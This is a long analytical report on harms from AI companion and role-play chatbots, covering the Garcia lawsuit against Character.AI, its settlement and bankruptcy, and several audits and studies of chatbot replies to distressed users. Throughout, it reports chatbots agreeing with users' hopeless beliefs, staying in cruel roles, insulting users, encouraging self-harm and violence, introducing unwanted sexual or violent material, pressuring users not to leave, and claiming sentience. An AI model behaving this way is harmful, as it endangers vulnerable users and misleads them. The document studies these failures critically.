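If Garcia's case had reached a jury, causation would probably have been the hardest part to prove. A plaintiff generally has to prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, or at least that the conduct was a substantial factor in it. She must also prove proximate cause, which means that the connection is close and foreseeable enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

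Suicide complicates proximate cause because American courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of responsibility between an earlier wrong and the death. But a hospital or jail may have to protect people in its custody from themselves, and some courts hold a defendant responsible if the wrong itself produced the mental state in which the person died. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing Garcia, tried to address this problem and says the complaint presents Sewell's suicide as the predictable result of months of manipulation by the characters.

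Conway dealt with the suicide mainly by asking whether the company had a legal duty to take care. She rejected the suggestion that it controlled Sewell as a hospital controls a patient. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers before they released the app, and Conway found that sufficient at that stage of the case.

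Conway discussed proximate cause in connection with suicide only briefly, when she addressed the failure-to-warn claim. A missing warning can't have caused an injury if the person who needed it would have ignored it or already knew the risk. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risk, and Conway found that allegation sufficient. At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that she would have done so and that taking the app away would have saved him.

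Prior illness doesn't automatically defeat a case. Under a long-standing rule, someone who wrongfully injures an unusually fragile person is responsible for the full injury, even if a sturdier person would have escaped it. So a company could not defend itself simply by showing that Sewell was depressed. It could, however, argue that the illness would have taken the same course without Daenerys, or that other events, such as trouble at school, explain the death at least as well. The cause was an open question. Sewell's therapist attributed his decline to social media without knowing about the chats.

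Statistics would help less than one might expect. In a civil case, a plaintiff has to show that a cause is more likely than not. Suppose that in a large group of similar teenagers, 10 would come to serious harm in a year without the app, and 15 do so with it. The app accounts for 5 of those 15 cases, or one in three. If R is the risk with the app divided by the risk without it, the share of cases due to the app is

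(R − 1) / R, which here is (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3.

The share passes one half only when R is greater than 2. So a study that found a 50 per cent increase in serious harm would be alarming, but would not by itself win any one family's case. Some American courts have reasoned this way about drugs and toxic chemicals. The calculation assumes that the app either caused the harm entirely or had no part in it, which may well be false for something as complicated as suicide.

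A family can, however, bring evidence about its own child. Chat logs come close to a minute-by-minute record of the user's exposure to the chatbot, which someone suing over a chemical rarely has. They show what the user wrote, how the character replied and whether the user's language changed afterwards. But they leave out how the user was away from the app, and despair that appears in a last conversation may have begun somewhere else.

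### Five settlements

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the Florida court they had reached an agreement. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, Character.AI, both founders and Google were parties to it, and settlements were also reached in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Dawn quotes the Florida filing as describing a "mediated settlement in principle" of all claims, which the parties still had to finalise. They did not disclose the terms. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties ninety days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

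A settlement doesn't establish that the company was at fault. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and would put a dead child's last messages in front of a jury. A family may accept to avoid years of litigation in which it might fail to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. When the terms are secret, outsiders can't use the size of the payment as a rough guide to how strong each side thought the case was.

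The settled cases have some value as evidence. If the quoted messages are genuine, they show that the software could produce such replies to a child, even if nobody can say what effect the replies had. They don't show how common this was, because lawyers choose the most serious cases, and a teenager who role-played with a mafia boss character for a year and came to no harm has no reason to sue.

The suits may also have changed the product. CNN reports that the changes that followed included pop-up messages directing users to mental-health resources, and in October 2025 the company announced that it would bar under-eighteens from open-ended chat. Fortune suggests that these measures might protect the company from further legal action as well as make the service safer. The company began making these changes before any verdict or signed settlement.

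### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's unredacted complaint. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells what it owns. Legal trouble was only part of the company's explanation. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and had more than $50 million in debt. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts its losses at $8–9 million a month. The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, cited both operational difficulties and legal and regulatory ones.

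Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. A judge has yet to approve either deal, and the hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. CNN reported in October that the app's owner would wind the service down if no sale went through.

The News International reports that 42 state attorneys general objected to the terms on which a buyer might receive users' chat histories, and that more than two million of the roughly 21 million US accounts belong to minors. Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive any under-eighteen accounts or data associated with them. That would protect children's privacy, but it also makes it important that somebody preserves the records,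 because a family that has yet to sue would need them as evidence.

Character.AI's Chapter 11 filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company, although a state can usually continue a suit to enforce its consumer laws. The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, people harmed before the sale would generally be unable to sue the new owner and would have to compete with other creditors for a share of the proceeds. An earlier draft of the sale rules would have treated a creditor's silence as consent. Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026) reports that the company dropped that paragraph. At least one minor has filed a statement in the case through a guardian.

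The bankruptcy does not cover Google, so Conway's decision that Garcia could pursue Google as a component maker now matters more to future plaintiffs than it seemed to in 2025, when Character.AI was still the obvious company to sue.

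## How could a story come to hurt the person playing it?

No court has yet examined at trial how a chatbot's replies could injure a user, so the explanations come from researchers, users and families. A testable explanation has to name what the user types, what the chatbot replies, how the reply affects the user, and when the software or the company could have acted differently. Six explanations come up repeatedly, and several could apply on the same evening.

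It also matters who introduces the harmful part. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika that users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to read most of the excerpts, and judged 29 per cent harmful. In some, the chatbot introduced violence or abuse, or urged the user towards it. In others, the user introduced it, and the chatbot joined in or did not object. The excerpts are more useful as examples, since the 29 per cent is a poor guide to ordinary use now. The models of those years were far weaker than today's, and people tend to post the chats that surprised them.

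### The character stays in role

Suppose that after an hour of typing the wife's lines, Ruth types that she herself doesn't want to be alive. The software mistakenly treats her words as the wife's, and Victor answers with his usual sneer. Ruth has told someone, perhaps for the first time, and received contempt. She may decide that telling a person would go no better.

A cheerful character can fail in the same way. In one of the Replika excerpts, the chatbot asked the user what they could do as a treat the next day. The user answered that they wanted to die, and the chatbot encouraged them as if they were about to take an exam.

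Breaking character can also harm the user. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for four months to five years. One had written about a feeling and received a reply in a markedly different tone, with a badge showing that a safety system had taken over. "It feels like a punishment," this person said. A user who feels punished for honesty might next time express such feelings only through the story, where they are harder to spot.

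### The character agrees

Chatbots tend to side with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. If Ruth tells a gentle character that she has ruined every friendship she ever had, it may reply that it understands why she has stopped trying. The reply sounds kind, but it leaves her more certain of something that may be false. A friend would have mentioned the people who still call her. The character makes a small mistake in going from sympathizing with her feelings to agreeing with her conclusion.

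Two of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed called their companions "yes men" and said they had to ask for criticism to get any. Asking is sensible for someone who wants an opinion on a short story, but a person in despair is unlikely to ask a chatbot to argue with them.

If Ruth writes that she is worthless, Victor can agree with her and stay perfectly in character, and his agreement can itself be abuse.

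### The insults fit

An insult in a story probably does most damage when the user already half believes it. Ruth is good at her job and would probably laugh if Victor called her hopeless with numbers. But if he tells his wife that nobody would notice she had gone, and Ruth has wondered the same about herself, she may keep thinking about it after she closes the app. A character's stored memory makes such an insult more likely because it can include what the user has disclosed about her real life. The company could prevent this by keeping real disclosures out of that memory, if it could identify them.

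The Replika excerpts contain insults such as "You're worthless" and "You're a failure", and the chats that Kentucky's attorney general quotes are similar. The user who was told "You're a failure" swore at the chatbot, which suggests that they rejected the insult. Someone who quietly agreed with it might never post the exchange, so collections of posted chats are likely to miss the people whom the insults hurt most.

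### The story rehearses self-harm

When the user's character self-harms and the chatbot's character treats it as ordinary or brave, the user may come to see self-harm that way too. Repeating such scenes might also make the idea of self-harm less frightening. According to an influential theory of suicide, which Liao and colleagues draw on in designing their test, people lose some of their natural fear of self-injury through repeated painful or frightening experiences, but nobody has shown that writing a scene counts as such an experience.

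Talking about suicide is not dangerous in itself. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites clinical research in which discussing suicidal thoughts helped patients, but adds that dwelling on fantasies of suicide may do no good and could make matters worse. A chatbot playing the other character would have to distinguish discussing from dwelling by the text alone, and the same scene might help one user and harm another.

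This explanation has the least evidence. The audits of Replika and Character.AI, described below, use simulated people who confide in a chatbot, and don't follow anyone through a story about self-harm.

### Violence arrives unasked

Sometimes the user types something harmless and the chatbot turns the scene violent. In one Replika excerpt, the user wrote only that their character fell to the ground. The chatbot's character then killed the user's character and did worse things after that, and the user replied, "What???!!!!" Most of the physical violence that Zhang, Li and colleagues found took place in role-play.

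Unwanted sexual or violent material was also the most common harm that people described to Eom and colleagues from their own experience. One person had lasting nightmares after companions introduced sexual violence mid-conversation. Another wanted a companion for working through emotions, but it began to bring up sex repeatedly. This user tried every remedy other users suggested, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks.

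A person can be upset in this way without being ill or lonely or having used the app for long. The software could prevent it by checking with the user before a sharp turn in the story, or by stopping when the user objects. Some of the people interviewed said that when they complained, the company or its staff suggested that they must have prompted the material themselves. That may be true in some cases, but a user can prompt such material without meaning to.

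### The character is hard to leave

Attachment can keep a person exposed to the other harms. Ruth visits every night, the character says it missed her, and after some months deleting it would feel like ending a marriage. She might then keep playing after she has stopped enjoying it. Zhang, Li and colleagues found Replika telling users that it would do anything to make them stay, and the companion in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* brought up suicide when its user tried to leave. A company could forbid such lines, but ordinary affection might make it just as hard to leave.

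One person told Eom and colleagues that they depended emotionally on ChatGPT: "I am not blind. I see that I am." Another compared a change of model to having a companion "ripped out of my arms". So attachment can hurt both while the relationship continues and when the company ends it. Most people who recognised these problems kept using companions, but the researchers had recruited users with a sustained habit, so they were unlikely to hear from anyone who had noticed the same problems and stopped.

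### Simulated people in crisis

Several teams have tested whether chatbots really produce the replies that these explanations require. The audit by Liao and colleagues, which they named MIRROR-Eval, provides evidence about staying in role, agreeing and insulting. Their six simulated people ranged from a thirteen-year-old girl to a widow of sixty-eight. Each talked to eight chatbots, ten times while thinking about suicide and ten times while planning it, which makes

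6 × 2 × 8 × 10 = 960

conversations of twenty turns. A language model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, or "red flags". They included shaming the user, playing down the danger, endorsing a hopeless belief and taking the place of professional care.

The researchers singled out conversations with at least five red flags. A single reply can receive several flags, so two or three bad replies might be enough to reach that number.

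| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five red flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The bully character did only slightly worse than the best friend, a difference of two conversations out of 120 each. The character presented as a therapist did worse than both.

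But the bully and the friend failed in different ways. While the simulated people were only thinking about suicide, the bully averaged about 15 red flags per conversation and the friend about 11. The gap came from shaming, which the bully did between four and five times per conversation and the friend almost never did. Once the simulated people were planning suicide, the friend averaged slightly more red flags, about 21 to the bully's 20. The friend tended to approve of what they had decided to do. It endorsed harmful beliefs twice as often as the bully and was more than twice as likely to push them closer to acting.

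In two conversations that Liao and colleagues print, the chatbot playing the friend answers partly as a narrator. It describes its own character's feelings in the third person, then elaborates on the user's plan as if writing the next scene. The simulated users had not been telling a story, but the chatbot turned what they confided into one, a clear example of a character staying in role. In one of these conversations, Character.AI's filter intervened only at the eighteenth turn, and the chatbot continued in the same manner at the nineteenth.

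The therapist character wasn't especially kind either. In another published conversation, it mocked a man for his drinking and for disappointing his wife. A user who chooses a character by its label may therefore get one that behaves differently from what the label suggests.

The bully may have done no worse overall because all three characters ran on the same Character.AI model and so may share its weaknesses, whatever their creators wrote. Language models may also be bad at playing cruel characters. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that they had most trouble with villains who are deceitful, selfish or manipulative, and often softened them or made them inconsistent. The paper blames safety training, which discourages those traits. One bully and one friend are too few to show how cruel and kind characters compare in general, but they do show that replacing Victor with a devoted husband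 would not by itself make the app safe for Ruth in a crisis.

### Noticing the danger is not enough

The audit also scored whether each chatbot recognised the risk. Grok fully recognised it in 85 per cent of its conversations but still received five or more red flags in 82.5 per cent. Among the four general assistants, better recognition was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies (a correlation of −0.165, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship).

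Companion apps often listened without judging when users were thinking about suicide, though about 60 per cent as often as general assistants did. They offered crisis resources or a referral in 5 per cent of those conversations, compared with 83 per cent for general assistants. When users were planning suicide, companion apps offered them in 18 per cent of conversations and general assistants in 97 per cent. In 170 of the 240 planning conversations with companion apps, the chatbot made suicide seem appealing or normal, nudged the user towards it, or gave information that could help the user carry it out.

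A company could detect distress accurately and still leave the user in danger if the character responds in its usual way. The general assistants' results show that software can do better, but not that it can do so while playing Victor, because the assistants weren't playing a character. Liao and colleagues could not tell whether the companion apps' failures came from the model's training, the character's instructions or some other part of the product.

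### How far to trust the scores

Some red flags are debatable. In one conversation, Grok told a simulated thirteen-year-old that her wish to vanish was real and mattered, and gave her two crisis lines in the same reply. The scoring model flagged this as endorsing a harmful belief, but Moore and colleagues consider it appropriate to acknowledge the painful feelings behind suicidal thoughts. Accepting a feeling is different from endorsing a belief, though the wording of the two can be very similar.

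Six experts reviewed the scoring model's definitions but did not check its scores against the conversations. Only four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", which the researchers then revised. That behaviour accounts for about three in ten of companion apps' red flags at the planning stage, so a narrower definition could have lowered their totals noticeably. The company that makes the scoring model also makes GPT-5.5, one of the two safest chatbots in the results. Liao and colleagues accept that their scoring model may favour some companies' chatbots and want to repeat the scoring with other models.

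The audit also used simulated people. A language model told to plan suicide for twenty turns keeps going, whereas a real person might close the app, ring someone or reply angrily. The model also has no mood for the chatbot to worsen, so the audit cannot test the effect on the user. The researchers set the conversations in Singapore and included some local English, which chatbots trained mainly on American users may have found harder to interpret. They gathered the data between May and July 2026, and companies have since replaced several of the versions tested. Even so, a quirk of scoring would not easily explain a gap as wide as that between 10 and 92.5 per cent.

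### Replika with other troubled users

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested a wider range of problems. They had a language model play nine people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the beliefs of "incels", men who blame women for their own lack of relationships. A clinical psychologist helped choose the character sketches. Each simulated person first chatted to Replika about everyday life, then raised risky subjects such as skipping meals or drinking to get through the night. The chats produced 1,674 exchanges, and a second model labelled 15.2 per cent of Replika's replies harmful.

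Agreement was the main problem. About 91 per cent of the replies were supportive or echoed what the user had said, and only 1.4 per cent refused something or set a limit. Agreeing did little harm when the user was talking sensibly, but when the user said they intended to do something dangerous, 72 per cent of the supportive replies were harmful. Replika promised to help one simulated user stick to a plan to go without food, and told another, who was withdrawing from people, "You don't need anyone else."

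The results by subject are uneven:

| What the simulated user raised | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Punishing exercise after eating | 62.5% |
| Nightly drinking to manage flashbacks | 56.2% |
| A knife brought into a sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Fantasies of violent revenge | 31.2% |
| Acting out a past trauma | 28.1% |
| Self-harm as a way of coping | 6.2% |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0.0% |

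The knife scene comes closest to dark role-play. In the revenge scenario, a man admits to imagining revenge and asks whether he is a monster, but nobody plays out a violent story. Only one simulated person took part, and each scenario stopped after fifteen turns, so the 31.2 per cent is about five replies and the 6.2 per cent for self-harm is about two. These counts are too small to rank the subjects precisely.

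Replika did best where the danger was obvious and worst where it sounded like discipline or coping, which is still a plausible pattern. A filter for talk of suicide would miss a chatbot praising someone for skipping dinner. In the trauma scenario, Replika readily agreed to help a user relive the event and asked what to do first. A therapist might also revisit a trauma with a patient, but would first find out whether the patient was ready.

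At first sight, 15.2 per cent is hard to square with Replika's 76.7 per cent in MIRROR-Eval. The smaller figure is a share of replies, and the larger a share of whole conversations. If each reply independently had a 15.2 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in twenty would be

1 − (1 − 0.152)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.96.

This doesn't reconcile the two results exactly, because real replies aren't independent and MIRROR-Eval required five red flags rather than one harmful reply. But it shows that a modest rate of harmful replies can lead to problems in most long conversations. The audits still disagree about suicide, where Juneja and Lomidze found almost no harmful replies. Their simulated users expressed suicidal thoughts without the detailed planning that made Replika's results much worse in the other audit, which may explain part of the difference.

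Their labels also need some caution. The labelling model's labels matched a human's on 86.8 per cent of 250 replies, but if only about 15 per cent of the replies were harmful, a program that labelled every reply harmless would have been right about 85 per cent of the time.

The researchers then repeated the test on Character.AI. They avoided openly toxic characters, which might have inflated the results, and chose a popular boyfriend and girlfriend instead. Even so, 35.7 per cent of the replies were harmful, mostly for the same reason as Replika's. Like the best friend in MIRROR-Eval, these characters could do harm even though nothing in their descriptions was cruel.

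### Do long conversations get worse?

If a story gradually leads its player into something darker, replies should become more dangerous as a conversation goes on. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. Ten models played companion characters in 1,300 invented situations, while another model played the user, with instructions to draw out a particular kind of harmful reply, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. Of the conversations with a single exchange, 9.8 per cent were unsafe, compared with 28.1 per cent of those with seven.

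The researchers conclude that longer interactions expose more failures, and they are right. But a longer conversation also has more replies in it that could go wrong. If the risk stayed at 9.8 per cent for every reply, independently of the others, the share of unsafe seven-exchange conversations would be

1 − (1 − 0.098)<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.51,

or about half. The actual share is much lower. The timing of the failures points the same way. In the unsafe conversations with seven exchanges, 16 per cent first went wrong at the opening reply, slightly more than the one in seven that an even spread would give.

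This doesn't rule out escalation. Some models almost never failed and others failed often, so an average across them can hide a growing risk in the worst. Liao, Li and colleagues found an average unsafe rate of 3.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 43.2 per cent for Qwen3-32B. The figures don't prove that characters grow steadily more harmful, but they do show that a company that tests only a chatbot's first reply will miss most of the failures. The test also covers only seven exchanges, a few minutes of Ruth's evening, so it can't show what happens over months with Victor.

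### What real conversations add

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 users, 391,562 messages in all, which they obtained from people who reported psychological harm or from their families. Every log showed signs of delusional thinking, and one user died by suicide. Most of the chats were with ChatGPT rather than a companion app. The study can't show how common such cases are, because it covered few users and selected them all for having been harmed.

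They do confirm that chatbots give real people some of the replies seen in the simulations. Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged the feelings behind them in about two thirds of cases, and discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56 per cent. In about one case in ten it encouraged or assisted self-harm. Its replies to violent thoughts about other people were worse. It encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged them in about 17 per cent. (One passage of the paper gives 17 per cent for encouragement, apparently by confusing the two.)

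In the logs, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Affection from the chatbot may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to express romantic interest. When a user expressed it, the chatbot became about seven times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

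Those claims matter especially for fiction. One of the 19 began by using a chatbot to write stories and came to believe it was a living version of a character. Another repeatedly used a chatbot for sexual role-play and pasted a special message into new chats to preserve the character's personality. The chatbot told this user that they had built a kind of consciousness. Ruth knows that Victor is software, and most people who enjoy role-play presumably know the same of their characters. But these two users came to take the story as real, and the chatbot's replies made that easier to believe.

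It was also hard to tell role-play from sincere statements. Moore and colleagues gave their labelling model each message along with the three before it, and they revised its instructions many times to stop it labelling role-play as sincere. In the end the model marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and two researchers who read them all confirmed 82. A live filter with the same error rate would interrupt many people who had expressed no such thoughts.

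Some users try to keep themselves separate from the story. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues strictly separated self and character during role-play. Another made a point of remembering that he was talking to a language model, and of being able to "always put it down". Ruth may do much the same when she closes the app and goes to bed. These habits may protect people, but they may also just come more easily to people who were never in much danger.

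## Do people who role-play get better or worse?

A chat log can show that a character insulted a user. To find out whether months of this role-play make the user worse, researchers have to measure how the user is doing more than once. Few have done this with people who role-play. Deng and colleagues come closest in *Beyond Her*. They interviewed 16 adult users of role-play characters and then tracked 102 adults for two weeks.

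### A week of role-play

All 102 participants had used role-play apps before. The researchers built a site modelled on Character.AI, with 500 of that service's most popular characters running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For seven days, participants chatted with characters of their choice for about ten minutes a day. They rated their mood with an emoji when they logged in, after five minutes and after ten. They also filled in an eight-question depression questionnaire before the week began, on its last day and after a further week away from the site.

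The group that the researchers call healthy scored low on every questionnaire. Of the three groups with raised scores, one was mainly anxious. Another was mildly distressed, with high loneliness and anxiety but moderate depression. The most distressed group scored high on loneliness, anxiety and depression.

The healthiest people had the darkest chats:

| Group | People | All flagged exchanges | Violence | Harassment | Self-harm |
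|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | 24.1% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Mildly distressed | 10 | 11.2% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Most distressed | 23 | 8.8% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

(The paper's text gives 11.8 per cent as the highest figure among the distressed groups, but its counts work out at 11.2 per cent.) Members of the healthy group averaged about 160 exchanges each over the week, slightly fewer than any other group, so more chatting doesn't explain the group's result.

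So a company that looked for troubled users by counting violent messages would mostly have found people who were fine. This fits many users' description of dark role-play as entertainment. But the table counts exchanges, not people, so a few keen players may account for much of the healthy group's total. Self-harm is also an exception, since the most distressed group had the highest share. That share comes from only 26 exchanges, which one or two people could have produced.

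Some of the flagged material was also very mild. The paper's example of harassment is a chat with Spider-Man's Miles Morales about "fat cats". Its example of self-harm is a user asking Walter White, the drug maker in *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die than go to prison. Deng and colleagues worry that the chatbot could not tell such a question from a real decision, but a fan of the series might well ask it.

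### Did the play get darker?

In this study, violence became less common as the days went by, the opposite of what we would expect if role-play tended to escalate. Violent exchanges fell from 11.6 per cent on the first day to 8.8 per cent on the seventh, and harassment fell from 8.0 to 3.8 per cent. Both declines were statistically significant. Self-harm stayed below half a per cent throughout.

This is the best evidence against escalation in real users, but the healthy group produced about three quarters of all the violent exchanges and four fifths of the harassment, so the overall trend mostly reflects that group. Violence could have risen among the 23 most distressed people without changing the total much. The figures also measure how often violence occurred, not how severe it was. And people trying out a new site may test its limits on the first day and then settle down.

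Within a day's chat, flagged content usually appeared some way in and often continued until late. Its timing was fairly steady from day to day in the healthy group and erratic in the others. Deng and colleagues suggest that healthy users were deliberately testing boundaries, while the chatbot was crossing the boundaries of vulnerable ones. That could be so, but the healthy group had 57 people and the others only ten or twelve each, so the smaller groups' averages would vary more even if everyone behaved the same way.

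The interviews contain some opposing evidence. One man kept starting sexual conversations with a character and said he had to be "very careful" not to take them further, because the system would give him anything. He described being drawn towards more extreme material and resisting it. A week of ten-minute sessions might be too short for that attraction to appear, whereas Ruth has spent an hour or two with Victor every night for months.

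### Harsh characters and romantic ones

Deng and colleagues also sorted the characters by the part they mainly played. Mentors and supportive friends went with better moods in every group. The results for antagonists and romantic partners were less even. The table gives the average change in the emoji score, in points:

| Group | Antagonist | Romantic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | +0.19 | +0.30 |
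| Mainly anxious | +0.80 | +0.82 |
| Mildly distressed | +1.17 | 0.00 |
| Most distressed | +0.31 | −0.12 |

People tended to feel better after a session with an antagonist, including the most distressed, who felt slightly worse after romance. This is the reverse of what we would expect if cruel characters hurt users and loving ones comforted them. But only two of these eight changes, those of the healthy and anxious groups with antagonists, are statistically significant by the usual test. The biggest number in the table comes from a group of ten people whose chats were spread over four kinds of character. The 0.12 fall in the most distressed group after romance is far too small and uncertain to support the researchers' conclusion that romantic characters are a particularly high-risk choice for vulnerable users.

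The category of antagonist is also broad, covering any character who provokes, criticises, competes or dominates. One participant happily cut an enemy to pieces alongside Sukuna, a villain from a Japanese comic, who cheered him on. Ruth's evenings with Victor would count too, though she is the target.

The emoji a user taps after five minutes may mostly reflect whether they got what they wanted. In the published examples, mood rose or held steady when the chatbot went along with violence, and sometimes dropped when it refused a sexual request. The emoji doesn't measure how the user treats their colleagues the next morning.

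For two interviewees, a rating taken during the session would have recorded the benefit but missed the harm that came afterwards. The one who went to a harsh character to vent was 23 and had used Character.AI for a few months. She said the character's replies "fueled" her anger, and that afterwards she was more likely to answer bluntly when someone "crossed the line". She also said that talking to a character calmed her down, and that she used to be a sad person and now felt happier. Both accounts may be accurate. The other interviewee felt comforted during chats, then felt bad when he realised he would rather talk to the character than to people.

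### The reported rebound in depression

Depression scores fell in the mildly distressed and most distressed groups while participants were using the site. Deng and colleagues report that scores in the mildly distressed group then rose significantly in the week after use stopped. They interpret this as a rebound, and in their abstract they describe short-term relief "masking longer-term deterioration".

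The printed numbers contradict each other. The test they used yields a score, Z, which grows as a trend becomes harder to put down to chance. Each Z corresponds to a single p-value, the probability of seeing a trend at least that strong if nothing but chance were at work. The paper prints Z = 1.05 and p = 0.040. For a two-sided test, which the researchers say they used for their other trends,

p = 2 × (1 − Φ(1.05)) ≈ 0.29,

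where Φ(1.05) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below 1.05. Elsewhere the same paper correctly gives 0.296 for a Z of 1.04.

A p of 0.040 would go with a Z of about 2.05, so perhaps the misprint is in Z. A third number makes that unlikely. The paper also prints τ, which expresses the same trend on a scale from −1 to 1. In this group's other two comparisons, Z is about 6.15 times τ. For the supposed rebound τ is 0.174, and

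6.15 × 0.174 ≈ 1.07,

which is close to the printed Z. The p-value is almost certainly the wrong one, and the rise is well within what chance would produce in ten people.

Taken at face value, the same table shows that both groups were still less depressed on day 14 than at the start (p = 0.036 for the mildly distressed, 0.001 for the most distressed).

That doesn't show that role-play helped them, because everyone in the study role-played. The researchers also formed the groups partly from the first depression score. Some people will have filled in that questionnaire during an unusually bad week, been placed in a distressed group for that reason, and then returned to normal. This effect, called regression to the mean, would lower a distressed group's average score even if role-play did nothing.

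Nor does the study cover the people in the lawsuits, since it excluded minors as well as people with serious mental-health conditions.

### How distress can pass for harm

If a study has no comparison group, natural recovery can look like a benefit of the chatbot. Comparing users with non-users can make chatbots look more harmful than they are, because distressed people may be more likely to seek out a companion.

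Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 200 of whom are in distress, and suppose that role-play has no effect on anyone. Half of the distressed adults take it up, for comfort or escape, which makes 100 users. One in ten of the other 800 take it up for fun, which makes 80 more. Then

distressed share of users = 100 / 180 ≈ 56%

distressed share of non-users = 100 / 820 ≈ 12%.

A survey of this town would find users more than four times as likely as non-users to be in distress. Researchers call this a selection effect, but a newspaper might report that role-play is dangerous.

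Now suppose a coin toss decides who role-plays. Each group of 500 will start with about 100 distressed people. If role-play has no effect, about 20 per cent of each group will be in distress at the end. If it causes distress in one in twenty of the 400 healthy players, about 120 of the 500 players, or 24 per cent, will be in distress. This gap is much smaller than the one in the survey, but only role-play or chance can explain it.

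Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey of 1,131 adult Character.AI users found that people who used the service mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than those who came for other reasons, while heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being. The researchers say low well-being may lead people to seek companionship there. Stanford HAI, part of the university where most of them work, gave its 2026 article on the study a less careful headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. The survey is one of the few studies to measure dark role-play, but it only counted how often such scenes occurred and did not test whether the people who played them felt better or worse than other users.

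### Following people for longer

Surveying the same people several times lets researchers check whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship came first. The psychologists Folk and Dunn did this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), a study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. They surveyed people four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

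Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both effects could be real, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and ask readers not to draw strong conclusions from it.

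*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using chatbots intensively, seeking companionship from them or confiding in them had lower well-being at the second survey and spent less time with others in person. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. However, use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The two were linked indirectly, through use at the second survey, which was measured at the same time as well-being. Someone whose friends moved away between the surveys might be sadder, see fewer people and chat more as a result.

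Another problem is that 63 per cent of participants dropped out, although most had simply left the website through which the researchers recruited. Those who came back had started with lower well-being and lighter use than those who did not, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that. Their answers do provide some evidence about escalation. Heavy users at the start tended to use the service more for companionship a year later, and to tell it more about themselves, but 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots by then. The study didn't measure role-play of any kind.

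Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used old Reddit posts to try to get closer to cause and effect. For people who wrote about "my Replika", they compared each person's posts in the year before they first posted in a Replika forum with those in the year after. They matched these people with similar Reddit users who talked about ChatGPT, voice assistants or no AI at all. The estimated effect is the change among Replika users minus the change in the matched group, which removes any trend that affects everybody. The study included nearly 2,000 Replika users, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

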